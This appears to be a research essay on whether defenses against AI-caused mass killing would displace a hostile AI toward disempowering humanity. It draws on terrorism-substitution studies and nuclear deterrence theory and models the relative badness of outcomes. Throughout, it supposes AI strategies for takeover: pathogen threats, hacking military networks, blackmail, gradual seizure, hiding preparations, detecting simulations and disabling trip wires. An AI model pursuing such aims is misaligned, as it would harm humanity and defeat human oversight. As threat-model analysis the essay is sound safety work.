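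Landes tested this idea by using foreign hijackings as a measure of the fad's strength. If the fad had been half as strong in the peak years, the United States would have had about 19 to 23 fewer hijackings. If hijackers had faced an 80% chance of capture instead of the actual 45%, the country would have had 68 to 78 fewer. Landes then used the pattern up to 1972 to estimate that, without screening or any further rise in the chance of capture, there would have been between 41 and 60 hijackings on top of the 11 that occurred.

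Screening cost a net $194 million over those years, or $3.24 million to $9.25 million for each hijacking deterred. But Landes counted only hijackings. If some deterred hijackers took hostages elsewhere instead, the cost per attack of any kind prevented was higher.

### What terrorists did instead

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, looked for such a switch in quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988. An attack is transnational if its victims, perpetrators or targets come from more than one country. They treat a terrorist group much like a business, with limited money and recruits to divide among its activities. If one type of attack starts to require more money or recruits, the group shifts toward other types.

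Their method, vector autoregression with interventions, predicts the number of attacks of each type from the numbers of every type in earlier quarters. This accounts for any tendency of, say, kidnappings to rise after a wave of hijackings. The model also has a variable for each policy, set to 0 before the policy starts and 1 afterward. If kidnappings were more frequent after metal detectors were introduced in January 1973 than earlier attacks would predict, the difference is the estimated effect of the detectors.

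After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but there were more kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers occupy a building and hold people hostage. *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism* (Sandler, Enders and Cauley, 1990) also found fewer hijackings and more hostage-taking of other kinds, but no discernible effect from international agreements.

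CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention programs, reports a 2006 review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley that pooled five studies of airport security. On average, hijackings fell by 6.25 per period and other attacks rose by 6.8, or about 1.1 additional attacks for every hijacking prevented. The reviewers found no statistically significant change in the two combined. Bocchino's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources* reports that Enders found one-for-one substitution into other complex attacks, so metal detectors changed the number of hijackings but not the number of terrorist incidents.

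Enders and Sandler helped write most of the studies in the review, so it is not an independent check on their work. Its figure of 6.8 averages over very different outcomes, including bombings and assassinations. A total that shows no significant change could still have risen or fallen somewhat.

When terrorists switch methods, they can do more harm even if the number of attacks stays the same. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, point out that kidnappings in the 1970s caused more casualties than hijackings. Kidnapping was a good substitute for hijacking because it offered the same rewards, including ransom, the release of prisoners and publicity. Hijackings rose again between 1978 and 1981, when some hijackers got past the metal detectors with plastic guns or bottles of liquid that they said was flammable.

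Enders and Sandler (2001), in *Patterns of Transnational Terrorism, 1970-99*, give a separate estimate for attacks that killed at least one person. It comes from a simpler model that they had fitted to data from 1970 to mid-1996. Leaving out the other policies and events, the model is

$$y_t = 4.037 + 0.406\,y_{t-1} + 5.62\,M_t,$$

where $y_t$ is the number of deadly attacks in a quarter, $y_{t-1}$ is the number in the previous quarter, and $M_t$ is 1 once airports have metal detectors. The detectors immediately add 5.62 deadly attacks per quarter. Since about 41% of any increase carries over into the next quarter, the long-run rise is 5.62/(1 − 0.406), or 9.46.

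When Enders and Sandler added data through 1999, the immediate rise shrank to between 4.5 and 4.7 and was barely significant. They concluded that the policies in the model might not have mattered much for deadly attacks. They still expected the fall in hijackings to hold up with more data, because it was large and long-lasting.

### Fewer embassy seizures, more assassinations

The United States fortified its embassies in 1976 and again in 1985. Enders and Sandler found that this reduced barricade missions in the long run but increased assassinations. Attacks on embassies had usually injured nobody. Once the buildings became harder to enter, terrorists killed embassy staff outside the secure grounds. Enders, Sandler and Cauley concluded in *Assessing the impact of terrorist‐thwarting policies* that diplomats ended up at somewhat greater risk.

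This is the closest case in this research to reverse displacement. The walls made it harder to seize people, but attackers could still shoot them in the street as easily as before. Similarly, secure command systems would make a country harder for an AI to rule but wouldn't protect anyone from a pathogen.

Assassination was in one respect a poor substitute for taking hostages, because it brought those terrorists publicity but gave them nothing to trade for money or prisoners. An AI that wants control and no longer needs human labor could get what it wants by killing people, so it might switch to killing more readily than the terrorists did.

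The evidence on embassies is weaker than the evidence on airports, however. In the model of deadly attacks, the 1976 fortification had no measurable effect, and the 1985 one was followed by 5.92 *fewer* deadly attacks per quarter. Preventing embassy attacks could not have caused such a fall, because those attacks rarely hurt anyone, and extra assassinations should have raised the number. Something else probably changed at about the same time. Enders and Sandler warn that their method has trouble separating a policy's effect from that of other events around the same date.

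### When blocking one attack reduces another

Metal detectors also reduced incidents involving diplomats. Enders and Sandler explain this by distinguishing substitutes from complements. Complements are things people use together, such as printers and ink, so if printers become more expensive, sales of ink fall too. Two types of attack can be complements if they depend on the same people, weapons or preparation, or if one makes the other more effective.

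Landes described how screening weakened a hijacker's bargaining position as well as making it harder to bring a gun aboard. The crew had more reason to think a threat was a bluff if the hijacker had been through a weapons search.

A single defense can make some other methods of attack less common and others more common. Metal detectors reduced incidents involving diplomats but increased kidnappings. Similarly, air filters might make an AI's threats of mass death less frightening but give it more reason to hack military systems. The forward rate combines these effects, so a low value would not show that the AI had no interest in other methods, because it might be using one more and another less.

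For an AI, killing and subjugation are complements if both depend on the same robots or missiles. Displacement is more likely when the two routes share less.

### Why terrorism became deadlier

In work published in 2000, Enders and Sandler found that the number of terrorist incidents fell after the Cold War while the likelihood of death or injury rose, according to the National Science Foundation's *Game Theorist Describes Unintended Consequences of U.S. Counterterrorism Policies*. Sandler thought security measures contributed, since terrorists who avoided protected buildings and attacked people instead might cause fewer recorded incidents but more suffering.

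Displacement was probably only part of the reason. Enders and Sandler also emphasize the growth of religious terrorism. Religious groups made up 11 of 48 active terrorist groups in 1992 and 25 of 58 in 1995. If new groups were more willing to kill, attacks would have become deadlier even if no existing group had changed its methods. The number of attacks also fell for political reasons, including less state sponsorship and less interest in Marxism.

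Changes in the number of attacks can also be a poor guide to changes in harm. In the three decades before September 11, 2001, transnational terrorism killed about 400 to 500 people a year. The four hijackings that day killed almost 3,000 people, but they would add only four to a count of deadly attacks. Someone who tracked only the number of attacks by hostile AIs could underestimate the harm by far more.

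### Why later studies found less displacement

Hsu (2011), in *Unstoppable?*, tested whether terrorists changed their weapons, targets or types of attack after three measures made attacks harder. The measures worked, and in most cases this kind of displacement did not follow. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, returned to one of those measures, airport metal detectors, and looked only at groups that had attacked aviation before airports installed them. They found displacement toward some alternatives and diffusion of benefits to others, meaning that those attacks also fell.

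The studies' results may differ largely because they covered different people. Enders and Sandler looked at totals for transnational terrorism, and kidnappings could rise worldwide even if no would-be hijacker turned to kidnapping. For many hijackers, a kidnapping would have served no purpose. According to Landes, 96% of those who hijacked American planes in 1969 were trying to reach Cuba, some for political reasons and others to escape prosecution. About a quarter of captured hijackers went to mental institutions.

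The database that Enders and Sandler used can count the forced diversion of an American domestic flight to Cuba as transnational terrorism if the hijacker had a political purpose, such as seeking asylum. A hijacker who wanted to get to Cuba would gain nothing by holding a diplomat for ransom instead. Some of the fall in hijackings may therefore have come from asylum seekers who gave up, and some of the rise in kidnappings from militants who had never hijacked anything. The totals would then look like one-for-one substitution even though few people had switched. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Hsu and Apel found some displacement among groups that had attacked aviation themselves.

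Hsu and Apel also used different data, from the Global Terrorism Database, which begins in 1970 and so covers only three years before the detectors. It includes domestic attacks, which outnumbered transnational ones by about three to one between 1970 and 2000. A group that switched from hijacking international flights to bombing targets at home could therefore disappear from Enders and Sandler's data but remain in Hsu and Apel's.

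Researchers later tested whether tighter security inside the United States after September 11 pushed attacks onto American targets abroad. *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism* (Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall, 2018) found no support for this in data from 1994 to 2013. This is evidence against displacement from one place to another, and crime-prevention reviews also find that such displacement is limited. It is weaker evidence about whether attackers change methods, which matters more for an AI.

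Two years later, however, Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2020), in *A Deadlier Post-9/11 Terrorism Landscape for the USA Abroad*, found that the attacks abroad had become more lethal. The share that killed someone rose from 23% before October 2001 to about 64% afterward. Without Iraq and Afghanistan, the increase was 18 percentage points instead of 41, so the wars there account for much of it. The rest might be a reaction to American security measures, or it might reflect changes in who was attacking.

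### What carries over to an AI

Metal detectors worked extremely well against hijacking, but some determined groups still found other ways to attack. The forward argument depends on this kind of substitution being possible, and the airport case makes that possibility hard to dismiss. An AI seeking control resembles those groups more than a hijacker who just wanted to get to Cuba, because it could achieve its goal in more than one way.

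The figure of 1.1 additional attacks per hijacking prevented is not an estimate of $f$, though, because terrorism data include many failed attacks, while $f$ covers only successful takeovers. The middle AI in the choice model substitutes one for one in attempts, yet its forward rate is only 0.53. Many terrorist groups could also carry out kidnappings, whereas perhaps only a very capable AI could take control of the world without mass killing.

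Terrorists substitute partly because their budgets are limited, so money they don't spend on hijackings is available for kidnappings. Enders and Sandler found signs of this limit in the number of deadly attacks per quarter. When it rose above about 21.5, it tended to fall straight back to that level, which they attribute to groups using up scarce resources. An AI with vast resources could prepare a pathogen and a plan to seize military systems at the same time, so filters would free up little for the second plan. It could still switch, because it needs to take over only once and would use whichever plan looked better. With both plans ready, it might switch much faster than the hijackers, who took about five years to find ways around the detectors.

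Enders recommended attacking terrorist groups' resources directly. In an account from the University of Alabama, he explained that freezing a group's assets reduces its ability to carry out every kind of attack, while making one kind harder encourages the group to choose another. Limiting a hostile AI's access to computing power or electricity would similarly work against both extermination and disempowerment.

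But direct action can provoke an attacker. After the United States used British air bases to bomb Libya in 1986, attacks on American and British interests jumped for three months and took about a year to return to their earlier level, according to Bandyopadhyay and Sandler. Governments can wait out a temporary surge in terrorism, but if a failed attempt to disable an AI provoked a successful takeover, things might never return to normal.

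Governments and terrorists also learn from one another's failures. In late 1971, a man who became known as D. B. Cooper parachuted from a hijacked plane with $200,000 and was never found. Seventeen others tried similar schemes, and all failed. By the end of 1972, the prospects were so poor that nobody else tried. Airlines could see how the hijackers escaped and modify the rear doors of their planes.

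A takeover attempt might offer no such chance to learn. An AI could work out in private how to get around a defense, and people would find out only when it acted. Terrorists want attention, and researchers compile databases of attacks largely from news reports, but an AI preparing a takeover would have strong reason to stay out of the news. If the first serious attempt succeeded, people could not collect data on later ones.

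## What deterrence theory says about aggression moving to a lower level

Nuclear strategists have also had to work without data on the event they most want to prevent. Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it likely to fail, as air filters would. Deterrence by punishment threatens the attacker with harm that would outweigh the gains from a successful attack, as nuclear retaliation would. Both can leave an attacker free to try something milder, and strategists have argued since the 1950s about how often attackers do.

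### The stability-instability paradox

Two countries that can destroy each other have good reason to avoid an all-out nuclear war. In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder argued that this makes smaller wars more likely, because an attacker can expect its victim to accept a limited defeat rather than start a war that would destroy them both. Scholars call this the *stability-instability paradox*.

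The argument grew out of the situation in Western Europe, where the United States had promised to answer a Soviet invasion with nuclear weapons. That promise became hard to believe once the Soviet Union could destroy American cities. In 1955, NATO had fewer than 25 effective divisions, against roughly 90 to 100 Soviet ones in Eastern Europe and the western Soviet Union (Kapur 2005, *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*). The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev relied on this reasoning when he threatened action against Berlin between 1958 and 1962. But the Soviet Union never invaded Western Europe, and the political scientist Robert Jervis doubted that nuclear stability made limited war safe, since an attacker could not be sure that the war would stay under control.

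For an AI, mass killing is the upper level and subjugation the lower one. The paradox goes further than forward displacement because, in Snyder's argument, stability at the upper level makes the lower level safer for the attacker, so a country that would have kept the peace might start a small war. In the choice model, filters make killing less attractive but don't change the odds of subjugation, so an AI that was already refraining would still refrain. Filters could nevertheless make subjugation safer for an AI if people who felt safe from pathogens became less willing to take drastic steps, such as cutting off its electricity. They could also make subjugation riskier, because governments that no longer feared mass death might confront an AI sooner.

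### What happened at Kargil

The best-known case outside Europe is the 1999 war between India and Pakistan over part of Kashmir. A year after both countries tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed the line dividing the territory and occupied a strip 8 to 12 kilometers deep near Kargil. The fighting killed more than 1,000 people. India had a much larger army, and in 1965 it had responded to an attack on Kashmir by widening the war. In 1999 it did not cross the line, and Pakistan withdrew in July under a US-brokered agreement.

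Most scholars of the region think the paradox applies here, but Kapur thinks they have the logic backwards. The paradox should embolden the side with the stronger conventional army, which will probably win if the war stays limited, and Pakistan was the weaker side. If nuclear escalation had been very unlikely, India could have crushed Pakistan with a full-scale invasion. Kapur thinks Pakistan dared to attack because a full-scale war might well have turned nuclear, which gave India a reason to hold back.

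Kapur relies partly on an interview with Benazir Bhutto, a former prime minister of Pakistan, who said that senior army officers believed nuclear weapons had ruled out an Indian conventional attack. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, are wary of such evidence because Bhutto was not in office during the war. They also note that India's army chief at the time said India decided not to cross the line mainly out of concern for world opinion, but that another scholar dismissed this explanation. They don't think the available evidence can settle the matter.

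If Kapur is right, a weak AI could be in Pakistan's position. It might seize a few data centers or a power company's network while threatening to release a pathogen if anyone shut it down, a threat that a stronger AI would not need. Good filters weaken this kind of blackmail, so they would make small non-lethal attacks riskier for the AI, which is the opposite of forward displacement.

### What the statistical tests found

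Researchers have also compared large numbers of country pairs, with conflicting results. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) found that war was far less likely when both countries had nuclear weapons, but that they took more risks in smaller disputes. Both findings fit the paradox. *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller, 2015) used different methods and found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars, and not significantly more or less belligerent at low levels.

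The choice of comparison is part of the problem. Most pairs of countries, such as Tanzania and Turkey, have nothing to fight about, so we can learn little from them about what India and Pakistan would have done without nuclear weapons. Suh's *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023) showed that Bell and Miller's separate finding on whether nuclear-armed states start more conflicts relied heavily on including every pair.

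Bailo and Goldsmith instead built an artificial rival for comparison. Their method, synthetic control, mixes other hostile pairs in whatever proportions best reproduce the real pair's record before both countries had nuclear weapons. The artificial India–Pakistan was 57% Egypt and Israel, 32% Greece and Turkey, and 11% Nicaragua and Costa Rica, with a trace of Chile and Argentina. If the real pair then fights more than the artificial one, nuclear weapons may be the reason. This happened in one of three cases:

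| Rivalry | Both nuclear from | Conflict afterward, compared with the artificial pair |
|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 1990 | Clearly higher |
| China and India | 1988 | About the same |
| North Korea and the United States | 2006 | Lower |

Even the positive result is weak support, because India and Pakistan helped make the paradox famous. The negative results also have limits. The North Korean data end in 2010. China and India didn't care very much about their disputed border by 1988, so there may have been little aggression to displace, whereas an AI that wants to control the world has far more at stake than either country did.

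Another possibility is that these studies looked for the wrong kind of conflict. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan, 2026) added a measure of indirect conflict, in which countries avoid fighting each other openly. Pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to engage in it. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's podcast episode about this work, *The Wars Nuclear Weapons Don't Prevent*, lists proxy wars, covert action and cyber operations among the methods. Powerful countries may have other reasons to use these methods, but the study shows how aggression can shift into forms that researchers weren't counting.

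Events in 2025 revived interest in the paradox. In May, India launched precision strikes on Pakistan after a series of insurgent attacks, Pakistan responded with similarly limited force, and the fighting ended with casualties in the dozens. Park (2026), in *Nuclear Opportunism and the Strategic Ceiling*, argues that both sides felt free to use force because neither expected a full-scale invasion. This time India, which had the stronger army, was willing to strike, which fits Snyder's argument better than Pakistan's attack in 1999 did. But Park interprets the cases rather than testing the theory against alternatives. Park also extends the paradox to countries with nuclear-armed partners in order to include Israel's war with Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, and this makes the theory hard to refute.

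The evidence does not support a general rule that preventing the worst kind of war leads to more small ones. The evidence for this effect is somewhat stronger for indirect conflict and for rivals who care a great deal about what they are fighting over.

### Choosing a milder attack or settling for one

A country that sends hackers or disguised soldiers instead of an invading army may have found the most efficient way to get what it wants, or it may prefer to invade but fear the response. Gannon, Gartzke and colleagues (2024), in *The Shadow of Deterrence*, modeled both situations and used the model to study Russia's behavior since the 1990s. Analysts call conflict between peace and open war the *gray zone*, and often treat it as a failure of deterrence. Gannon and colleagues argue that it can be a partial success, because an attacker that holds back does less harm than it could.

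To distinguish the two, they look at whether the attacker behaves differently when the threat of a wider war is greater. An attacker that chose the milder method for its efficiency should be unaffected, while one that fears escalation should hold back more. In an article for E-International Relations, they compare three countries:

- Estonia joined NATO in 2004. In 2007 Russia launched cyberattacks on it, which Estonian law enforcement handled.
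- NATO was very unlikely to defend Georgia. In 2008 Russia attacked it openly with massed conventional forces.
- Ukraine was not a member either, but it bordered several countries that were. In 2014 Russia seized Crimea with disguised troops and then backed separatists in the east.

Gannon and colleagues found a similar pattern in 82 Russian interventions between 1994 and 2018, which were less intense against NATO members. The countries also differed in other ways. For example, Georgia had two breakaway regions and Estonia had none. But if Russia had considered only what was at stake, it should have used more force in Ukraine than in Georgia, because Crimea has an important naval base. They conclude that the threat from NATO explains part of Russia's restraint.

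They write about states, but people would face the same puzzle if they caught an AI hacking military networks rather than preparing a pathogen. Suppose refraining is worth 0.30 and two AIs have these chances of success:

| AI | Killing, without filters | Killing, with filters | Subjugation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Displaced | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

With the filters in place, both AIs attempt subjugation, so an observer could not tell them apart. The efficient AI would have done the same without the filters. The displaced AI would have tried to kill people, so the filters reduced its chance of taking over from 0.80 to 0.60, and $f$ is 0.75. Officials might decide that the filters were a waste of money, since neither AI is using a pathogen. If they let the filters wear out, the efficient AI would still attempt subjugation, but the displaced AI would try to kill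 people instead.

Gannon and colleagues were able to compare Russia's conduct toward neighbors with different degrees of protection. An AI trying to take over the whole world would offer no such comparison, and it may act only once. Developers could vary the defenses in simulated scenarios to see whether a model changes its method, although a model that detected the simulation might behave differently.

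An AI's choice of a milder method is also weak evidence of how badly it wants power. Kenkel and Schram (2024) analyze crises between nuclear states that can also compete at lower levels and find that the more determined side may take less risky or less decisive measures.

### Defending every level

Western governments had two broad answers to the paradox during the Cold War. One was to make a limited war more likely to turn nuclear, so that nobody would dare start one. Kapur describes how the United States stationed troops in Europe mainly as a trip wire, since an invasion would involve them at once and might set off a nuclear war. It placed tactical nuclear weapons there for a similar reason. It also planned limited nuclear strikes that would spare many Soviet targets, because a threat to use a few weapons was easier to believe than a threat to use them all.

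The other answer was to build conventional forces that could stop an invasion. In 1967, NATO adopted a strategy called *flexible response*, which combined the two. The alliance would try to meet an attack with the same level of force and escalate if that failed. Many Europeans worried that stronger conventional defenses would make war more likely, because they might suggest that the United States would rather fight a long war in Europe than use nuclear weapons. Kapur thinks the absence of a Soviet attack suggests that American efforts to raise the risk of escalation worked, but makes no claim about whether Soviet leaders ever intended to attack.

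A more recent objection is that an attacker who starts losing at the lower level may escalate. In January 2022, Gannon, Gartzke and colleagues noted in *Why Did Russia Escalate Its Gray Zone Conflict in Ukraine?* that the United States had committed $2.5 billion in defensive aid to Ukraine since 2014 and that Russian-backed separatists were gradually losing. Russia could accept its loss of influence, delay defeat by continuing as before, or invade. They warned that getting better at gray-zone conflict can push an adversary into riskier behavior.

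Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022. Echevarria (2025) argues that NATO had designed its deterrence for attacks like those of 2014, not for a large-scale invasion. This fits the warning, but Russia also wanted to stop NATO's expansion, and it might have invaded a weaker Ukraine sooner. *When Deterrence Fails* (Schram 2020) reaches a similar conclusion using a model in which a country can use low-level attacks to slow a rival's rise. Being better at these attacks can provoke the rival into responses that leave matters worse.

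For an AI, escalating from disempowerment to extermination would be reverse displacement. Better filters could prevent this by also making killing less likely to succeed. Gannon and colleagues likewise recommend strengthening defenses at every level of conflict, so that an adversary cannot get around a strong defense at one level by escalating. Neglecting the lower level is not obviously safer, either. In *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, Schram finds that the risk of accidental nuclear escalation may mean that a country needs larger conventional forces to deter an attack.

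An AI version of the trip wire might automatically cut power to data centers if an AI seized a military network. That would make subjugation riskier without making killing more attractive, since an AI needs electricity for both. The trip wire would work only if the AI could not disable it or find another source of power. A false alarm could also do a lot of damage.

### A lower level with no way back

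Gannon and colleagues suggest that tolerating gray-zone conflict is sometimes prudent if it relieves pressure that might otherwise lead to war. That makes sense when the victim can recover. Within months, Pakistan gave up the ground it had taken at Kargil. Ukraine lost Crimea in 2014 but had almost eight years to strengthen its army before the full-scale invasion. But disempowerment is permanent by definition, so it is a serious loss even if it is less violent than extermination.

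Nuclear rivals also hold back because each can retaliate. Filters block an attack without hurting the attacker, so even Buterin's claim that partial failure would deter a powerful AI holds only if survivors could make the AI regret trying. Punishing the AI after a successful takeover would be impossible. Maass (2025) considers punishment after the fact a poor way to deter even states from aggression short of war, and prefers making such aggression more burdensome in advance and denying states a clear path to success.

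Rivals such as the United States and the Soviet Union also expected to keep dealing with each other, so each had a reason to preserve some trust and leave the other a way out of a crisis. An AI that expected to win permanently would have little need for human trust afterward. Future dealings with humans would matter to it only if they made refraining from aggression more worthwhile.

The comparison works better before a takeover is complete. An AI might gain control in small steps, none of which seems serious enough to justify shutting down a power grid. Russia similarly used disguised soldiers to give other governments an excuse not to respond. People could still reverse the early steps if they noticed them, but they might not know after which step they could no longer stop the AI.

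## How much better disempowerment is than extermination, and what changing the outcome is worth

If air filters lead an AI to rule people instead of killing them, billions of people live who would have died. The value of that change depends on how bad permanent rule by an AI would be. The *relative loss*, $d$, is the loss from disempowerment when the loss from extermination is set at 1. For example, $d$ is 0.3 if disempowerment is 30% as bad as extermination, and more than 1 if it is worse.

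### What a defense is worth after displacement

Let $P_X$ be the probability of extermination and $P_D$ the probability of disempowerment. The expected loss is

$$P_X + d\,P_D.$$

A lethality-specific defense that lowers $P_X$ by one percentage point raises $P_D$ by $f$ points, so that reduction is worth $1 - fd$. A control-specific defense that lowers $P_D$ by one point raises $P_X$ by $r$ points, so that reduction is worth $d - r$.

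Someone who ignored displacement would value each point cut from the probability of extermination at 1. The table shows how much of that apparent value remains, using the forward rates from the choice model and a rate of exactly 1:

| $d$ | $f$ = 0.53 (middle AI) | $f$ = 0.94 (stronger AI) | $f$ = 1 | $f$ = 1.14 (takeover becomes likelier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 91% | 90% | 89% |
| 0.3 | 84% | 72% | 70% | 66% |
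| 0.6 | 68% | 43% | 40% | 31% |
| 0.9 | 52% | 15% | 10% | −3% |
| 1.2 | 36% | −13% | −20% | −37% |

If $d$ is small, filters keep most of their value even under complete displacement. Against the middle AI, they keep about half their value even if $d$ is 0.9, because that AI often fails at subjugation.

A lethality-specific defense does harm when $d$ is greater than $1/f$. In the case where filters raised the chance of takeover, they replaced a 0.70 chance of extermination with a 0.80 chance of disempowerment. This does harm if $0.80d$ is greater than 0.70, or $d$ is greater than 0.875.

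A control-specific defense helps only if $d$ is greater than $r$. In the first example of reverse displacement, the defense turned a 0.70 chance of disempowerment into a 0.50 chance of extermination, so it helped only if $d$ was above 0.71. If $d$ were 0.5, the defense would have raised the expected loss from 0.35 to 0.50, even though it made takeover less likely.

A higher $d$ therefore makes filters less valuable and secure command systems more valuable.

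### Deaths in attempts that fail

These formulas leave out people who die in takeover attempts that fail. If $K$ is the expected loss from failed attempts, a lethality-specific defense is worth

$$\Delta P_X\,(1 - fd) + \Delta K,$$

where $\Delta P_X$ is the fall in the probability of extermination and $\Delta K$ is the fall in the expected loss from failures. A control-specific defense needs the same extra term.

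The term for failed attempts can be large. Without filters, the middle AI tries to kill people and fails a quarter of the time. If a failed attempt kills 10% of people, a loss of 0.10, the expected loss is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.10, or 0.775. With filters, the AI attempts subjugation and fails 60% of the time. If those failures are wars that kill 30% of people, and $d$ is 0.5, the expected loss is 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.30, or 0.38. The filters reduce the expected loss by about 0.40, whereas the formula without failed attempts gives a reduction of 0.55.

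Filters could also reduce deaths from failed takeover attempts. Redwood Research points out that a measure could do this even if it doesn't prevent takeover in the long run. It adds that with many rogue AIs, at least one is more likely to benefit from mass death, for example from a pandemic. In such cases, filters would save lives even if $f$ and $d$ were both 1.

A defense can also do damage in futures where no AI attacks. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a case in which governments can remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism by forming a strong world government, which would permanently make the future 5% less valuable. Forming it would lower the expected value of the future from 99% of what it could be to 95%. A biodefense program that gave officials permanent emergency powers could also lose more value than it protected, even if it didn't redirect any hostile AI toward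 disempowerment.

### Counting the people now alive

The simplest argument for a small $d$ is that dying is much worse than losing political control. A person who lives comfortably under an AI still has friends, children and most of an ordinary life. According to one reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, most people care far more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls the resources of the universe.

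Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, distinguishes a *person-affecting* view, which considers only the interests of existing people, from an *impersonal* view, which also counts all future generations that might exist. Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for later work. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, defends focusing on how AI affects the billions of people alive today, noting that outside debates about AI, hardly anyone asks why a decision isn't based on its effects over billions of years.

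But a person-affecting view does not guarantee a small $d$. Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence, and that good superintelligent AI could extend this to about 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Bostrom uses these figures to ask when people should accept the risks of building such an AI, but they also bear on $d$:

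| If there is no takeover, people live | Under the AI's rule, people live | $d$, counting only years of life |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 40 years | 0 |
| 1,400 years | 1,400 years | 0 |
| 1,400 years | 40 years | 0.97 |

In the last row, the average person loses 1,400 years of life from extermination and 1,360 from disempowerment. So if stopping a takeover would have led to an AI that cured aging, people who survive under a hostile AI without those treatments lose almost as much as people who are killed. If the hostile AI shares the treatments, survivors may lose very little, at least in length of life.

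A single value of $d$ also has to average over disempowerment outcomes that differ in quality. In AI 2027, people live in luxury for a while after losing control. Redwood Research mentions a grimmer possibility, in which an AI that cares only slightly about humans keeps them alive in a shelter while it boils the oceans and destroys the biosphere.

### Counting the long-run future

On an impersonal view, what becomes of civilization matters most, because the people alive today are a tiny fraction of everyone who might ever live. Whether the AI spares today's population may make little difference to that outcome, since the AI would control the long-run future either way. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) observes that an AI that disempowers or kills humanity will probably build a growing civilization of its own.

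*Beyond Existential Risk* classes a future of almost no value as an existential catastrophe even if the misaligned AI that creates it conserves humans, as people have conserved giant pandas. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, also groups extinction and permanent disempowerment together as near-term catastrophes that leave the future with roughly zero value. On these views $d$ is close to 1.

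Many people care about both the living and the long run. Let $w$ be the share of the loss from extermination that comes from the long-run future, $d_{\text{now}}$ the relative loss for people now alive, and $d_{\text{future}}$ the relative loss for the long run. Then

$$d = (1-w)\,d_{\text{now}} + w\,d_{\text{future}}.$$

Suppose $d_{\text{now}}$ is 0.1 and $d_{\text{future}}$ is 1. Then $d$ is 0.19 if the long run makes up a tenth of the loss, 0.55 if it makes up half, and 0.91 if it makes up nine tenths. Much of the disagreement about $d$ therefore comes from different views of $w$.

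Humanity may not have a long future to lose, which would make $w$ smaller. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, if the risk of extinction is high in every century, the future is probably short, and removing this century's risk is worth at most about as much as the century itself. With a 20% risk per century, for example, humanity could expect about four more centuries. If people now alive account for the first of them, $w$ is about 0.75 and $d$ is about 0.78. The argument is much weaker if the danger is temporary, because a civilization that survived it could last a very long time.

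The value of the AI's own civilization also matters. Forethought says that anyone who considers AI takeover bad in the long term must judge that this civilization would be worse than one under human control, and it suspects most readers will agree. Someone who thought the AI's civilization would be about as good would see little long-run loss from either extermination or disempowerment, so for them $d$ would depend almost entirely on what happened to people now alive.

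Another challenge to a high $d$ is that survivors might not need much of the universe. If value rises in proportion to resources, an AI that leaves humans only the Earth has taken nearly all the potential value. But *Beyond Existential Risk* also considers the view that value has an upper limit, which a happy and free society of a hundred billion people might come close to. Redwood Research estimates that preserving the Earth would take less than a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually use, so even an AI with slight concern for humans might leave them enough for such a society. On this view $d_{\text{future}}$ could be small, but only if people under the AI were as free and happy as in that example, which seems unlikely if the AI had just taken power by force.

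MacAskill thinks even a common-sense utopia might be only slightly better than the present, compared with the best futures humanity could reach. *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects the idea that nearly all futures are either close to the best possible or almost worthless. Some disempowered futures might therefore fall in between, with a $d_{\text{future}}$ somewhat below 1.

Estimating $d_{\text{future}}$ by comparing takeovers that people survive with takeovers that kill them would be misleading, because an AI that spares people voluntarily probably cares about them a little and may build a better civilization for that reason. Filters save people without making the AI any kinder. The long-run future after forward displacement could therefore be nearly as bad as after extermination, even if AIs that spare people voluntarily usually build better futures.

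A planner who is unsure which ethical view is right might average $d$ across the views, but the result depends on how the views are weighted. Setting the loss from extermination at 1 on every view leaves out how much more is at stake on some of them. A person-affecting view counts about eight billion lives, while an impersonal view may count vastly more. If the planner measured the losses under both views on one scale before averaging, even a modest credence in the impersonal view would bring the average close to 1. Giving each view equal weight would put it nearer the middle.

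### Outcomes worse than extermination

Disempowerment could be worse than extermination if an AI kept people alive in misery. Suppose each person has 40 years left to live, and an ordinary year is worth 1. A person who dies now loses 40. A person who instead spends those 40 years in conditions worth −0.5 a year loses 60, so $d_{\text{now}}$ is 60/40, or 1.5.

Redwood Research accepts that outcomes as bad as death or worse are possible. For example, an AI might hurt people to carry out a threat against someone who cares about them. But it thinks active malice is unlikely, partly because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the humans now alive.

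In the long run, the concern is that the future might contain astronomical suffering. In *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill tentatively estimates that, allowing for uncertainty about ethics, suffering deserves about 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a disempowered future contains as much suffering as a good future would contain happiness, and that it is otherwise no better or worse than extermination. With those weights, $d_{\text{future}}$ would be between 1.2 and 1.5, and filters that caused complete displacement would do harm.

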